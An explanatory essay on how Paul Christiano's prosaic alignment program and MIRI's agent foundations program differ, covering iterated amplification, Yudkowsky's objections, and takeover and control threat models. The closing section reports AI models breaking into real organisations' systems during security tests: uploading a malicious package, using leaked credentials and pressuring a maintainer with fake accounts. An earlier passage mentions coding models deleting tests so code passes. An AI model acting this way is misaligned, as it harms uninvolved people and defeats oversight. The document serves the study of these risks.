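# How Paul Christiano's prosaic alignment program and MIRI's agent foundations program disagree about method

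## The two research programs and their 2018 exchange

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want and do not pursue other goals. It gets harder as systems become more capable than the people in charge of them, because those people can no longer judge the systems' work by looking at it. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, looks for ways to train ordinary machine-learning systems that keep them aligned however capable they become. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held that one must first understand what intelligence and agency are, then design a safe system from that understanding. The two sides have argued about this since about 2016. They share most of their worries and disagree largely about method, that is, about what a researcher should do first when nobody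 knows how to solve the problem.

Christiano calls a system "aligned" if it is trying to do what the person it works for wants, regardless of how competent it is. Suppose an assistant buys apples for a client because it believes the client likes them, when the client prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the client wanted. Knowing more about the client would make it better at the job but no more aligned. Some writers use the word more broadly, for instance to include working out what people's values really are.

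### Prosaic alignment, agent foundations and iterated amplification

Christiano's program, prosaic alignment, is research on aligning prosaic AGI, his term for artificial general intelligence that comes from scaling up known machine-learning methods, with no new idea about how intelligence works. The research covers superhuman systems too. Christiano also wants the aligned system to be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as the unaligned systems that others could build with the same technology. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

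MIRI's program is the older of the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years he had concluded that aligning such an AI would be a problem in its own right. By its own account, MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018. This work is known as agent foundations, and its best-known advocates were Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. It deals with idealised agents, and its topics sound remote from actual AI products. Logical uncertainty, for example, concerns the odds that a reasoner should give to a mathematical claim it has not had time to prove. Naturalised induction is about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, and work on "tiling agents" is about how an agent could justifiably trust a successor more capable than itself. The program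 also includes decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well.

Much of the argument between the two sides has run through one concrete proposal of Christiano's, iterated amplification. It starts with a person, H, and a weak AI model, A[0]. The person receives many copies of the model as assistants, splits a hard question into easier ones, hands these out and puts the answers together. This is the amplification step. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, at a fraction of the time and cost. The new model, A[1], then serves as the assistant in the next round, and the procedure repeats:

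A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

One reason to expect this to lead far is that, with ten assistants in each round, the amount of human work the model stands in for grows roughly tenfold per round. A[2] stands in for a person helped by ten imitations of a person, and A[3] for 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 person-sized pieces of work. Nobody has to assemble all these helpers, because only one person and ten copies of the model are working at any moment, and the trained network does the rest. The arrangement also keeps the overseer ahead of the trainee, because a person with several copies of the current model should be a better judge than the current model alone.

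*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from the spring of 2018, sets out the assumptions on which all this depends. Distillation must copy the team without introducing new aims. Amplification must robustly preserve alignment. At least some human experts must be able to keep amplifying until the system reaches arbitrarily high ability at the task.

### Four shared premises

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher who worked at MIRI, wrote a map of the disagreement. She described it as a choice between aligning "messy" AI, such as a system that gradient descent finds (the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors), and developing "principled" AI from a theory of good reasoning. Taylor did not referee the two programs. She listed eighteen intuitions, on the ground that people can more easily agree about how compelling a single intuition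 is than about the merits of a whole research program. Six of them lead towards agent foundations, and Soares confirmed to her that these resembled his own. Eight lie behind Christiano's work. The remaining four she took to be common property:

- Weak orthogonality: high intelligence is compatible with silly goals. A brilliant planner could devote itself to making paperclips.
- Instrumental convergence: very different goals favour the same dangerous means. An AI with almost any task does better with more computers and with operators who do not switch it off, so it has a reason to look obedient until they no longer can.
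- Edge instantiation: the highest possible score on a sensible-looking objective usually lies somewhere strange. An AI with orders to maximise customers' satisfaction ratings gets the best total by filling in the forms itself.
- Patch resistance: a rule against one failure leaves the underlying fault in place. Forbid the AI to fill in the forms, and frightening the customers into giving top marks becomes the next-best plan.

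These premises show that both MIRI and Christiano worry about AI, though the dispute is often misread as one in which only MIRI does. Both expect a capable system to turn out badly unless someone finds a real solution, and both distrust a string of ad hoc fixes. There was also some overlap higher up the list. One of the six intuitions on the agent-foundations side is that an agent can learn simple rules of reasoning that carry over to questions without quick feedback, as astronomers do with distant galaxies. Christiano mostly agreed, and for this one problem he favoured an approach in the style of agent foundations, though he would have gone about it differently from MIRI.

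Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's ambition to find a way to turn any AI capability into an equally powerful aligned one. She thought that if this was impossible, researchers would probably discover a crisp reason why as they tried, and that the reason would be worth knowing. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented at length on her post, was more pessimistic than either camp. He doubted that aligned systems could match unaligned ones, since aligning a system to complicated human values adds overhead. He also doubted that such "messy" obstacles would ever lead to the clean impossibility result Taylor hoped for.

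### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his understanding of iterated amplification and his reasons for thinking it would not work. Christiano inserted replies between the paragraphs, and the annotated text was published as Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw version, and he did not claim he could state Christiano's position in a form Christiano would accept. The document is informal and contains no experiments. It is valuable because Christiano's replies record what he conceded.

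Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. If a crowd of decent people carry out the steps of a computer program that none of them understands, their decency does not affect what the program does. He called such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules for producing Chinese sentences without understanding them. Christiano agreed with this principle but said his plan did not depend on aligned parts making an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures in the way a system optimises. He planned to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He granted that aligned agents could still end up collectively running an unaligned search, and that the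 scheme would then have gained nothing.

A hostile reader in the comments took this as a claim to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, and called it self-delusion. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal. He then named three ways the pressure could return: people in the system might deliberately optimise hard to keep up with rivals, messages might spread through the system because they are good at spreading, and the imitated humans might occasionally start scheming. He said he was struggling with all of these, though he saw plausible approaches to them.

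Yudkowsky next questioned whether the agents would be capable enough. He asked how agents who live for a single day, barely long enough to learn algebra, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error surface. He chose this example because it has no everyday metaphor to rely on. He thought the agents would either fail to invent it or succeed by blindly executing a larger intelligence that they did not understand, and the second outcome would raise the worry about composition again. Christiano rejected this argument outright. In his view, they disagreed about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and he proposed to test that.

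In a discussion under the post, Christiano asked a doubter whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could really fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. The doubter conceded the point for a week each, but he still expected failure with ten minutes each, even if ten million scientists were compared with one who had a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine that nobody in it understood. His reason was that a week, unlike ten minutes, leaves time to absorb what others have found and add something. Christiano replied that a group could hold a theory in pieces, with one person responsible for each constraint it must satisfy, and asked for an example of a mental operation that such a group could not perform. He conceded that a flash of creative insight might need a brute-force search to replace it, and that a powerful search could turn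 up answers that fool whoever has to evaluate them. The safety of the scheme therefore depends on how securely people who each do a small piece of the work can evaluate an answer. That question is narrower than the one Yudkowsky had asked, and it is still open.

Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification. The program searches through possible Go moves, trains a network to predict the result of the search, and then searches again with the better network. Yudkowsky answered that this loop stays accurate because the rules of Go determine who wins, whatever the program predicts. Without that external score, he argued, a network that plays slightly better the longer it runs can only train its successor on the evaluations it eventually settles on, so the successor can't improve beyond them. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot beat letting a person think for as long as they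 like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has little time. Yudkowsky would trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but as he understood the scheme, it gave each simulated person only one day and started with agents less intelligent than an average human.

Yudkowsky was attracted to the proposal's use of imitation because perfect imitation would avoid a difficulty he called "X-and-only-X". A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is far harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as sending out phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. Reward-based training checks only that the cube is solved, whereas a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. Christiano agreed about perfect copies but said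 he was not counting on them, because he did not think they were feasible. He deferred the difficulty to two subproblems. "Informed oversight" means that a smarter overseer, with some view into the weaker model's internal workings, can tell when an action has a hidden purpose. Worst-case reliability means finding the situations in which a model would behave badly, or showing from its internals that there are none. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism about either. He wrote that if someone showed him that one of them was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

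Yudkowsky continued to discuss the imitation approach, and Christiano again conceded most of his points. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is harder to build a program whose Go play a scholar cannot tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. A machine able to copy a person exactly would therefore already be a dangerous superintelligence, and developers would need it before the safety scheme could start. If the copy is less exact, the original problem returns to a degree that depends on the kind of error. A copy known to differ from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent would be fairly safe, but one that merely passes for human in conversation would offer no protection against anything a human cannot detect. Christiano replied that his argument requires the imitations to do no harmful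 optimisation and had never depended on their being faithful. They could make many mistakes, and a good design would let them lose competence without losing alignment.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was to a method the two had discussed earlier, in which developers train a very large number of predictors, hoping that some are honest, and use real people's behaviour to weed out the rest. He thought it would require prohibitive amounts of computing and human labour. Christiano had by then grown pessimistic about the method for his own reasons, and had shifted his hopes to verification and transparency (techniques for looking inside a model).

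Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, summarized the exchange as four objections, concerning composition, ability, imitation and the resources needed to weed out bad predictors. He worried most about ability and imitation, which seems right because the other two objections were less pressing. Christiano had accepted the logic of the composition objection and stated a condition that would answer it, and the objection about predictors applied to a technique he no longer favoured. The objections about ability and imitation remained unresolved, since Christiano had answered one with a prediction and the other with two unsolved problems.

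### A whole scheme or a list of subproblems

Yudkowsky cared less about any single objection than about how they combined. He could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". In his view, high-fidelity imitation would require the developers to have a superintelligence before they began, while lower fidelity would allow hidden purposes into the system. Weak agents could not do the work. Agents who lived longer than a day would do better, but the developers could not then collect enough training examples. He thought each of Christiano's replies answered one point and probably made another worse.

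Yudkowsky also listed what would change his mind. The imitators would have to arrive before unaligned AI caused a catastrophe. Imperfect copies, and copies of teams of copies, would have to preserve the goodness of the people they imitate. Together they would have to be able to carry out a pivotal act, a single use of a powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. Finally, there would have to be a practical way to trust the powerful learner that does the copying. Yudkowsky asked why developers who could trust such a learner to imitate faithfully wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. He concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned and powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence".

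Christiano's answer works like a mathematical induction. Informed oversight at each stage needs an overseer smarter than the trainee. Amplification supplies that overseer, and it is safe if the model from the previous stage was aligned. Christiano added to one reply that all of this depended on amplification working and the induction holding. In the comments he argued that Yudkowsky and Soares kept imagining a vast gap in intelligence between the system in training and its supervisor, when developers would always have a slightly weaker system to supervise with. This answers the charge of circularity, because each stage relies only on earlier ones, but a failure at any stage spoils every later one.

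*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that the weak point is the step from A[n] to A[n+1]. Alignment is always relative to a set of tasks and a set of powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can only filter spam. Let T[n] be the tasks A[n] takes on and P[n] the actions open to it. It is easy to believe that a procedure could keep A[n+1] aligned on T[n] with P[n]. But the scheme needs A[n+1] to be aligned on the larger set of tasks T[n+1] with the greater powers P[n+1], and saying that a step "preserves alignment" doesn't guarantee this. The paper also argues that fixing a method until nobody can find another flaw is no substitute for a principled reason to think that flaws are unlikely. In the discussion under it, Wei Dai gave the answer Christiano would have wanted. Each step should preserve corrigibility, a disposition to help the user and keep the user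 in control. A system might have more room for error in learning corrigibility than in learning a full set of human values, though Dai added that this advantage might be illusory.

Christiano solicited such criticism that spring through a contest, *Prize for probable problems*, which offered money for objections to his approach. Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

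### Which program the difficulties count against

At the end of his comments on Yudkowsky, Christiano called the objections legitimate difficulties and agreed with them "to a large extent", though he thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed his current beliefs. He was unsure how hard Yudkowsky thought the difficulties were. His impression was "just about as hard as solving alignment from scratch", and he did not see why. He suggested that they really disagreed about the alternatives. In his view, any approach to alignment, including agent foundations, has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, keep harmful optimisers from arising inside a trained system and rule out hidden side purposes. He did not think work on tiling agents, decision theory, naturalised induction or logical uncertainty would make these problems qualitatively easier, and it looked to him "like procrastinating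 on the key difficulties". He thought such research could probably make progress and would help a little, but he preferred to address philosophical questions as they came up while building a particular scheme. He thought agent foundations could bear on the difficulties directly mainly if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap.

A commenter who knew the views at MIRI disputed the last point. Soares expected an aligned AGI, if one came at all, to combine ordinary narrow machine learning with components unlike anything in use in 2018, so he did not expect to abandon machine learning. On this reading, the two sides disagreed mostly about how far existing tools could go towards solving the hard part of the problem, and less about how much agent foundations would help.

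Christiano's argument is comparative. It may show that a difficulty does not favour MIRI's program over his, but it does not show that his own scheme will work. Yudkowsky's argument applies an absolute standard that both iterated amplification and agent foundations fail, so it does not favour MIRI's program either. He acknowledged that failure, writing, "I can't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI," and thought it odd to expect anyone to have a nearly workable scheme already. In his view, a sane researcher has ideas that address some problems and create others, and clearly identifies what remains unsolved. By that measure, he thought Christiano had done something rare. The idea that imitating trustworthy humans would avert many default disasters struck him as a direct attack on a real difficulty, and possibly a vital one. Although he thought the approach would fail as it stood,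 he recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use" and wished that Christiano could say how to use more. That recommendation makes sense if one believes that every available approach is failing and that good ideas are scarce.

### Main texts, 2016 to 2026

- 2016: Christiano argues on his blog for research on aligning prosaic AGI.
- 2017: Taylor publishes her list of eighteen intuitions.
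- 2018: Yudkowsky's critique appears with Christiano's replies. In the same year OpenAI describes the first small experiments with iterated amplification, in which an algorithm takes the place of the human.
- 2020: Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares iterated amplification with ten other schemes. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, takes current machine learning as given and asks of each scheme whether its training objective is the right one, whether the trained model would really pursue it, and whether the scheme is competitive.
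- 2021: Christiano describes his research method in an essay. MIRI begins to publish a series of long debates between its researchers and others in the field, which Shah and Yudkowsky close.
- 2024: MIRI (2024), in its June newsletter, reports that it has parted ways with its agent foundations researchers.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 2026: Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, review how the book has aged. In November Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviews Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

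Both parties' positions had changed considerably by the end of this list. MIRI says that it added engineering-heavy research in 2017, and that by 2020 its leaders doubted that its existing research directions, or the field's, would produce results in time. It now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment. Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, told Patel that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

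### The questions left over

The 2018 exchange mixed several disagreements, and a person could side with Christiano on one and with Yudkowsky on another. One is whether anyone can align a system produced by deep learning. Christiano's program relied on informed oversight and worst-case reliability, which both presuppose that this is possible.

They also disagree about whether an aligned system must be competitive. Christiano treats a large handicap as almost enough to rule out an approach. Yudkowsky's test was whether the system could carry out one pivotal act, which requires a good deal of power but perhaps not the ability to keep up with every rival indefinitely.

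Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about the order of work. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in thought comes from "better understanding, not cleverer tools", while Christiano expects understanding to come from trying to make a specific scheme work and finding out where it fails.

Experiments can settle the last of these. Christiano hoped to learn from simple tasks how far people can split up their thinking. Such a result would resolve the puzzle about the one-day mathematicians, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether a model more capable than all its overseers was hiding something from them.

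## Whether systems built by deep learning can be aligned at all

In 2018, Christiano's hopes rested on solving two subproblems, informed oversight and worst-case reliability. They are worth solving only if systems built by deep learning can be aligned. Some MIRI researchers thought such systems probably could not be. They expected an aligned AI to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and they expected disaster if AGI was built before anyone had that understanding. Christiano had already answered them in a November 2016 blog essay, where he argued that prosaic AGI should be the largest focus of alignment research even though nobody knew how to align it.

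### Christiano's case for trying

The essay began with a gap between what developers could build and what they could control. In 2016 they could already write code that might, with enough computing power and adjustment, outperform people at a wide range of tasks. The likeliest method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns a higher score. Developers knew how to score profits or points in a game, but had no idea how to score whether a system acts in particular people's interests. Christiano imagined a company run entirely by software that had learned to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods than any human firm, but it might also extort people and manipulate governments. Its shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of its computers and its reward signal. Prosaic AGI would not close this gap, because by definition it would be built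 without any new idea about how intelligence works.

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and for thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that depend on understanding how to think. If AGI did need a new idea, it would probably still use many of the same techniques and have the same problems. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within fifteen years, and AI that arrived early was more likely to be prosaic.

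Christiano put a bound on how much researchers could gain by waiting until the design of the AI is known. Knowing the design multiplies the expected value of their work by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. The gain is that large only if work on one design is useless for every other. In that case, if p = 0.25, a researcher who spends 100 hours on the most likely design can expect 25 useful hours, while one who knew the design would get 100, four times as many. If work on the wrong design kept half its value, the first researcher could expect 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 useful hours, and knowing the design would help by a factor of only 1.6.

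A reader objected that the right figure was the probability of the least likely design. Suppose a research community divides its effort in proportion to the odds, and a design with a 5% chance is the one that gets built. Only a twentieth of the effort went into that design, so knowing in advance would have multiplied the relevant effort by twenty. Christiano answered that he meant the expected value of the next hour of work, which would go to the most likely design, and he agreed that an unlucky researcher could lose far more. The bound also assumes that researchers can list the candidate designs and do something useful about at least one of them. MIRI doubted that they could do anything useful yet. If progress requires an idea about intelligence that nobody has had, lacking that idea is a bigger problem than not knowing which architecture will be used.

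Christiano thought nobody had good reason to be very confident that the problem was unsolvable. That claim covers every method anyone could ever devise, so it is hard to get right, just as it is hard to be sure that nobody can break into a computer system. He thought the existing arguments for infeasibility were not nearly rigorous enough to justify such confidence.

Christiano added that demonstrating infeasibility would be extremely valuable. Developers would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, and that they would have to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of infeasibility before they seriously considered a different approach to building AI. If the problem were easy, researchers should be able to find at least a candidate solution quickly and move on. The argument therefore supports trying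 under almost any estimate of the difficulty, so it provides very little evidence about whether the attempt will succeed.

### A recipe for every kind of AI

In the discussion of Taylor's 2017 list, Christiano described a more ambitious goal than a single aligned system. He wanted a transformation that takes an arbitrary AI and returns an aligned one of equal ability. This goal is as sweeping as the claim that alignment is infeasible, which requires ruling out every possible solution. The transformation has to work on every possible AI, so one design it cannot align is enough to refute Christiano.

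Wei Dai asked Christiano to state the goal formally. If the goal was a procedure that could turn an arbitrary AI into an equally efficient aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work, Dai thought it was obviously impossible. Christiano then weakened the goal. For each research program that might produce powerful AI, such as the search for better network designs and training algorithms to run on ever larger hardware, he wanted a recipe for using the program's intermediate products to build an aligned AI that could compete with its final output. The extra effort should grow more slowly than the effort put into the program itself. He suspected that such recipes exist for some programs and that others can be shown to be hopeless.

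Christiano himself described a case that might be hopeless. A translation system might build a model of how people judge translations and then search for the text that the model rates highest. The search that makes the system useful could also make it good at finding text that people overrate. Christiano said this kind of algorithm could well be an insurmountable obstruction, in which case his most ambitious goal would be impossible.

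Dai had two further objections. The first was that a proof that one design cannot be aligned would not persuade many people to stop, because they would assume some other design could be. The second was that separate recipes for aligning two technologies might not cover a system that combines them. Christiano thought the first was no great problem, since people who accepted the proof could either switch to a safer line of research or agree that the dangerous one needed other safeguards. He planned to deal with combinations one at a time, starting with those developers seemed likely to use, and admitted that the program had little chance without new abstractions. The weaker goal is easier to defend than the original one, but a recipe for today's networks would leave open whether their successors could be aligned.

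### What training leaves unspecified

MIRI's doubts start from the fact that gradient descent produces a working system but no explanation of why it works. Many internal mechanisms could have produced the same behaviour on the training examples, and they may behave very differently on other inputs. Without knowing which mechanism the system uses, nobody can confidently predict what it will do outside training.

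Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem is that a system trained to do X may also do other things that its score doesn't reflect. A Rubik's Cube program that secretly sends phone signals scores the same as one that only solves cubes, however many cubes the developer tries. A developer who thinks of phone signals can test for them, but the program could do endless other things. According to *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, this gives careless developers an advantage, because they can optimise for X at once while careful ones must first solve new basic problems. Yudkowsky did not call these problems unsolvable, and guessed that they and similar difficulties would plausibly add two years to a project.

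Christiano traced the problem to reinforcement learning. It optimises a system only for X, he wrote, but optimising for X is liable to produce a system that is itself optimising for Y, and whose actions then serve both purposes. He proposed informed oversight followed by worst-case reliability. Informed oversight would catch the transmitter in a program that the overseer is examining. To let the overseer see inside the system, the system could share part of its network with a second network that writes explanations, so that the explanations draw on the same internal information as the program. Worst-case reliability would establish whether the system would ever write such a program.

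Both steps require access to the inside of the network. Christiano agreed with MIRI that observing good behaviour isn't enough, but disagreed about whether developers could get the access they needed. In 2018 he reported that he seemed to be making continuous significant progress. He wrote that the problems were difficult in that someone still had to solve them, but that he saw no evidence that they were difficult in the way that typical open problems in computer science are.

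By 2022 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. That June he published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, but he did not claim that alignment was impossible in principle. He thought researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claimed that existing methods would not reach even that standard in the time available and without a second chance after a fatal mistake.

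Several items on the list concern deep learning directly. Natural selection optimised human ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that training a system on a goal, even an exact one, does not give the system that goal. He also argued that training corrects beliefs more reliably than aims. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but an unintended aim goes uncorrected if it fits every training example as well as the intended one. He therefore expected a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment.

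Rewards also depend on what reaches a sensor or a human judge, and no known method reliably makes a system care about the things in the world behind those signals. Yudkowsky's example was that nobody knows a test of a webcam's picture that only safe worlds would pass. Looking inside the network might help, but training a system against a detector of bad thoughts would partly select for bad thoughts that the detector misses. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares made the general point that engineers grow a modern AI rather than craft it, so they know the procedure that adjusts the numbers but not how the numbers produce its behavior.

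Christiano considered natural selection a weak analogy for deep learning, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he preferred the comparison with animal breeding. If people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, with the smartest of the friendly ones carefully running the program, he thought the humans they bred would quite likely stay friendly throughout the present range of human ability, and that their friendliness would plausibly break down only far beyond it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents and sides mostly with MIRI about method, replied that the humans might learn to game the breeders' tests. She added that the breeders would be starting from friendly people, who already exist, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from. Neither analogy is strong evidence, because evolution is only one case of a blind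 process producing general intelligence and the breeding program is imaginary.

Evidence from current systems is more relevant but hard to interpret. Earlier coding models fairly often deleted a program's tests to make it pass, and newer ones do this less. In a 2026 online discussion of Yudkowsky's list, one participant took the change as a sign that training can shift a model's aims from appearing to succeed towards actually succeeding. Another replied that nobody knows what is in the models now and that there is no reliable way to decide what goes in. Both can be right, because the same change in behaviour would appear whether a model had come to care about working programs or had merely learned which shortcuts its developers penalise.

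### Ignorance of how deep learning generalises

Kosoy wrote that researchers do not understand how deep learning generalises, meaning how a network's behaviour on its training data extends to new inputs. They do not know what conditions the data and the measure of error must meet for a network to generalise well, or what determines how many examples it needs. Researchers had made some progress by analysing idealised, extremely wide networks mathematically and by finding experimentally that a network's performance varies regularly with its size, but Kosoy thought a full understanding was still far away.

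This matters to Christiano's program because its safety arguments depend on assumptions about what training will find. According to Kosoy, alignment researchers who use any mathematical model here tend to reason as if networks performed a limited form of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simpler ones. She called this a great starting point but said that deep learning is known to work differently, since even simple limited versions of Solomonoff induction would take far too much computation. The model does not explain grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its examples suddenly starts to get new ones right after much more training, or adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes so small that people would overlook them but that make a network fail. Kosoy concluded that an alignment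 scheme could look sound in theory and still misgeneralise catastrophically in practice.

Christiano had conceded much of this in 2022. He called the relevant questions about generalisation subtle and said that people mostly did not know the answers, although he expected them to learn a lot in advance. Kosoy doubted that they would learn enough in time unless development stopped. She also endorsed Yudkowsky's argument that unknown factors mostly make a good future with AI less likely, because such a future is a narrow target. In his analogy, if a rocket's designers overlook something important, the oversight is much more likely to blow up the rocket than to improve its fuel efficiency.

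The rocket argument is a strong case against deploying a powerful system with present knowledge, but a much weaker case that deep learning cannot be aligned, because people can reduce their ignorance. Kosoy concluded that developers should stop advancing AI capabilities and think first, and she named both theory and experiments on existing algorithms as ways to make progress, which would include a good deal of work on deep learning. She therefore disagrees with Christiano partly about the schedule and partly about whether a brute-force method is a sensible place to look for safety. She thinks hidden aims become more likely the more an AI's abilities come from brute force, and that someone who understood how agents work could design one with a goal people know how to specify.

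### Christiano's estimate in 2026

Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in 2026. In the announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that his essay from ten years earlier described the present well. In that essay, he had suggested that a large neural network, coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and then trained by reinforcement learning, might reach human-level thinking. He wrote it before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. One of the essay's premises has thus held up well. Researchers no longer need to argue that the prosaic route deserves a 10% chance, and the dispute about feasibility now concerns the systems that companies are building.

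His one regret about the essay was that it emphasised new methods too much and scientific understanding too little. He now thinks understanding should be the large majority of alignment work. This brings him closer to MIRI, though he was talking about understanding machine learning rather than a theory of ideal agents.

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most of these methods fall into three groups: adjusting training in the hope that models will generalise well, building monitoring and restrictions so that a malicious model could not do much harm, and trying to detect misalignment. He fears that the methods within each of the first two groups would fail together. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. Monitoring would stop working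 once people could no longer recognise a malicious act even when someone pointed it out. Detection would still reveal the problem, but developers might have no good response.

A commenter found the forecast incoherent because Christiano had written in the same post that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent". The commenter asked how current methods could have a 70–80% chance of scaling to superhuman systems when they did not work on current ones. Christiano answered that by the methods breaking down, he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By this standard the methods have not failed yet, since existing systems will not take over. He also thought developers were not pushing the methods anywhere near their limits.

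The commenter accepted the definition but thought that most of what people call alignment research consists of adding training tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and saw little reason to expect this to work on a superintelligence. Christiano said that he counted such adjustments among existing methods and probably gave them better odds than the commenter did, though neither offered a calculation.

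Christiano's figure depends heavily on his definition of a breakdown. A model that cheats on its tasks and deceives people about its work does not count if it cannot seize power. The figure also concerns what the methods could achieve if developers used them well. Christiano thinks there is a very good chance that the methods will not fundamentally fail but that developers will still fall short in applying them. In the 20–30% of cases where the methods do fundamentally fail, people might still find a new method or agree not to build uncontrollable AI. His overall probability of an AI takeover is also close to 20–30%, but he called the match a bit coincidental. He is working on a new method himself through ARC's attempt to explain neural networks from their internal computations.

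### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026 developers found that their models had broken into other people's computers during security tests. OpenAI disclosed such a case on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment in September. In each incident, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a target machine. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

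In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points midway through the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

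In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had diagnosed two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they did. Claude's break-ins served the purpose its testers had given it, unlike the transmitter in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example, which serves a hidden purpose. The break-ins fit the simpler half of X-and-only-X, in which a measure of success leaves out something the developer also cares about, in this case strangers' property.

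Something similar happened in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, with the safeguards of released models switched off. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem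 was especially marked in Mythos 5.

These results support MIRI's premise about prediction, because Anthropic could neither foresee what its model would do in an unfamiliar situation nor fully explain it later. The company had audited its models before release, but the audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Afterwards, its researchers had full access to the model and its training data but could not identify a single root cause. They also withdrew their July claims about the model's beliefs, saying they had relied too much on what the model itself had written.

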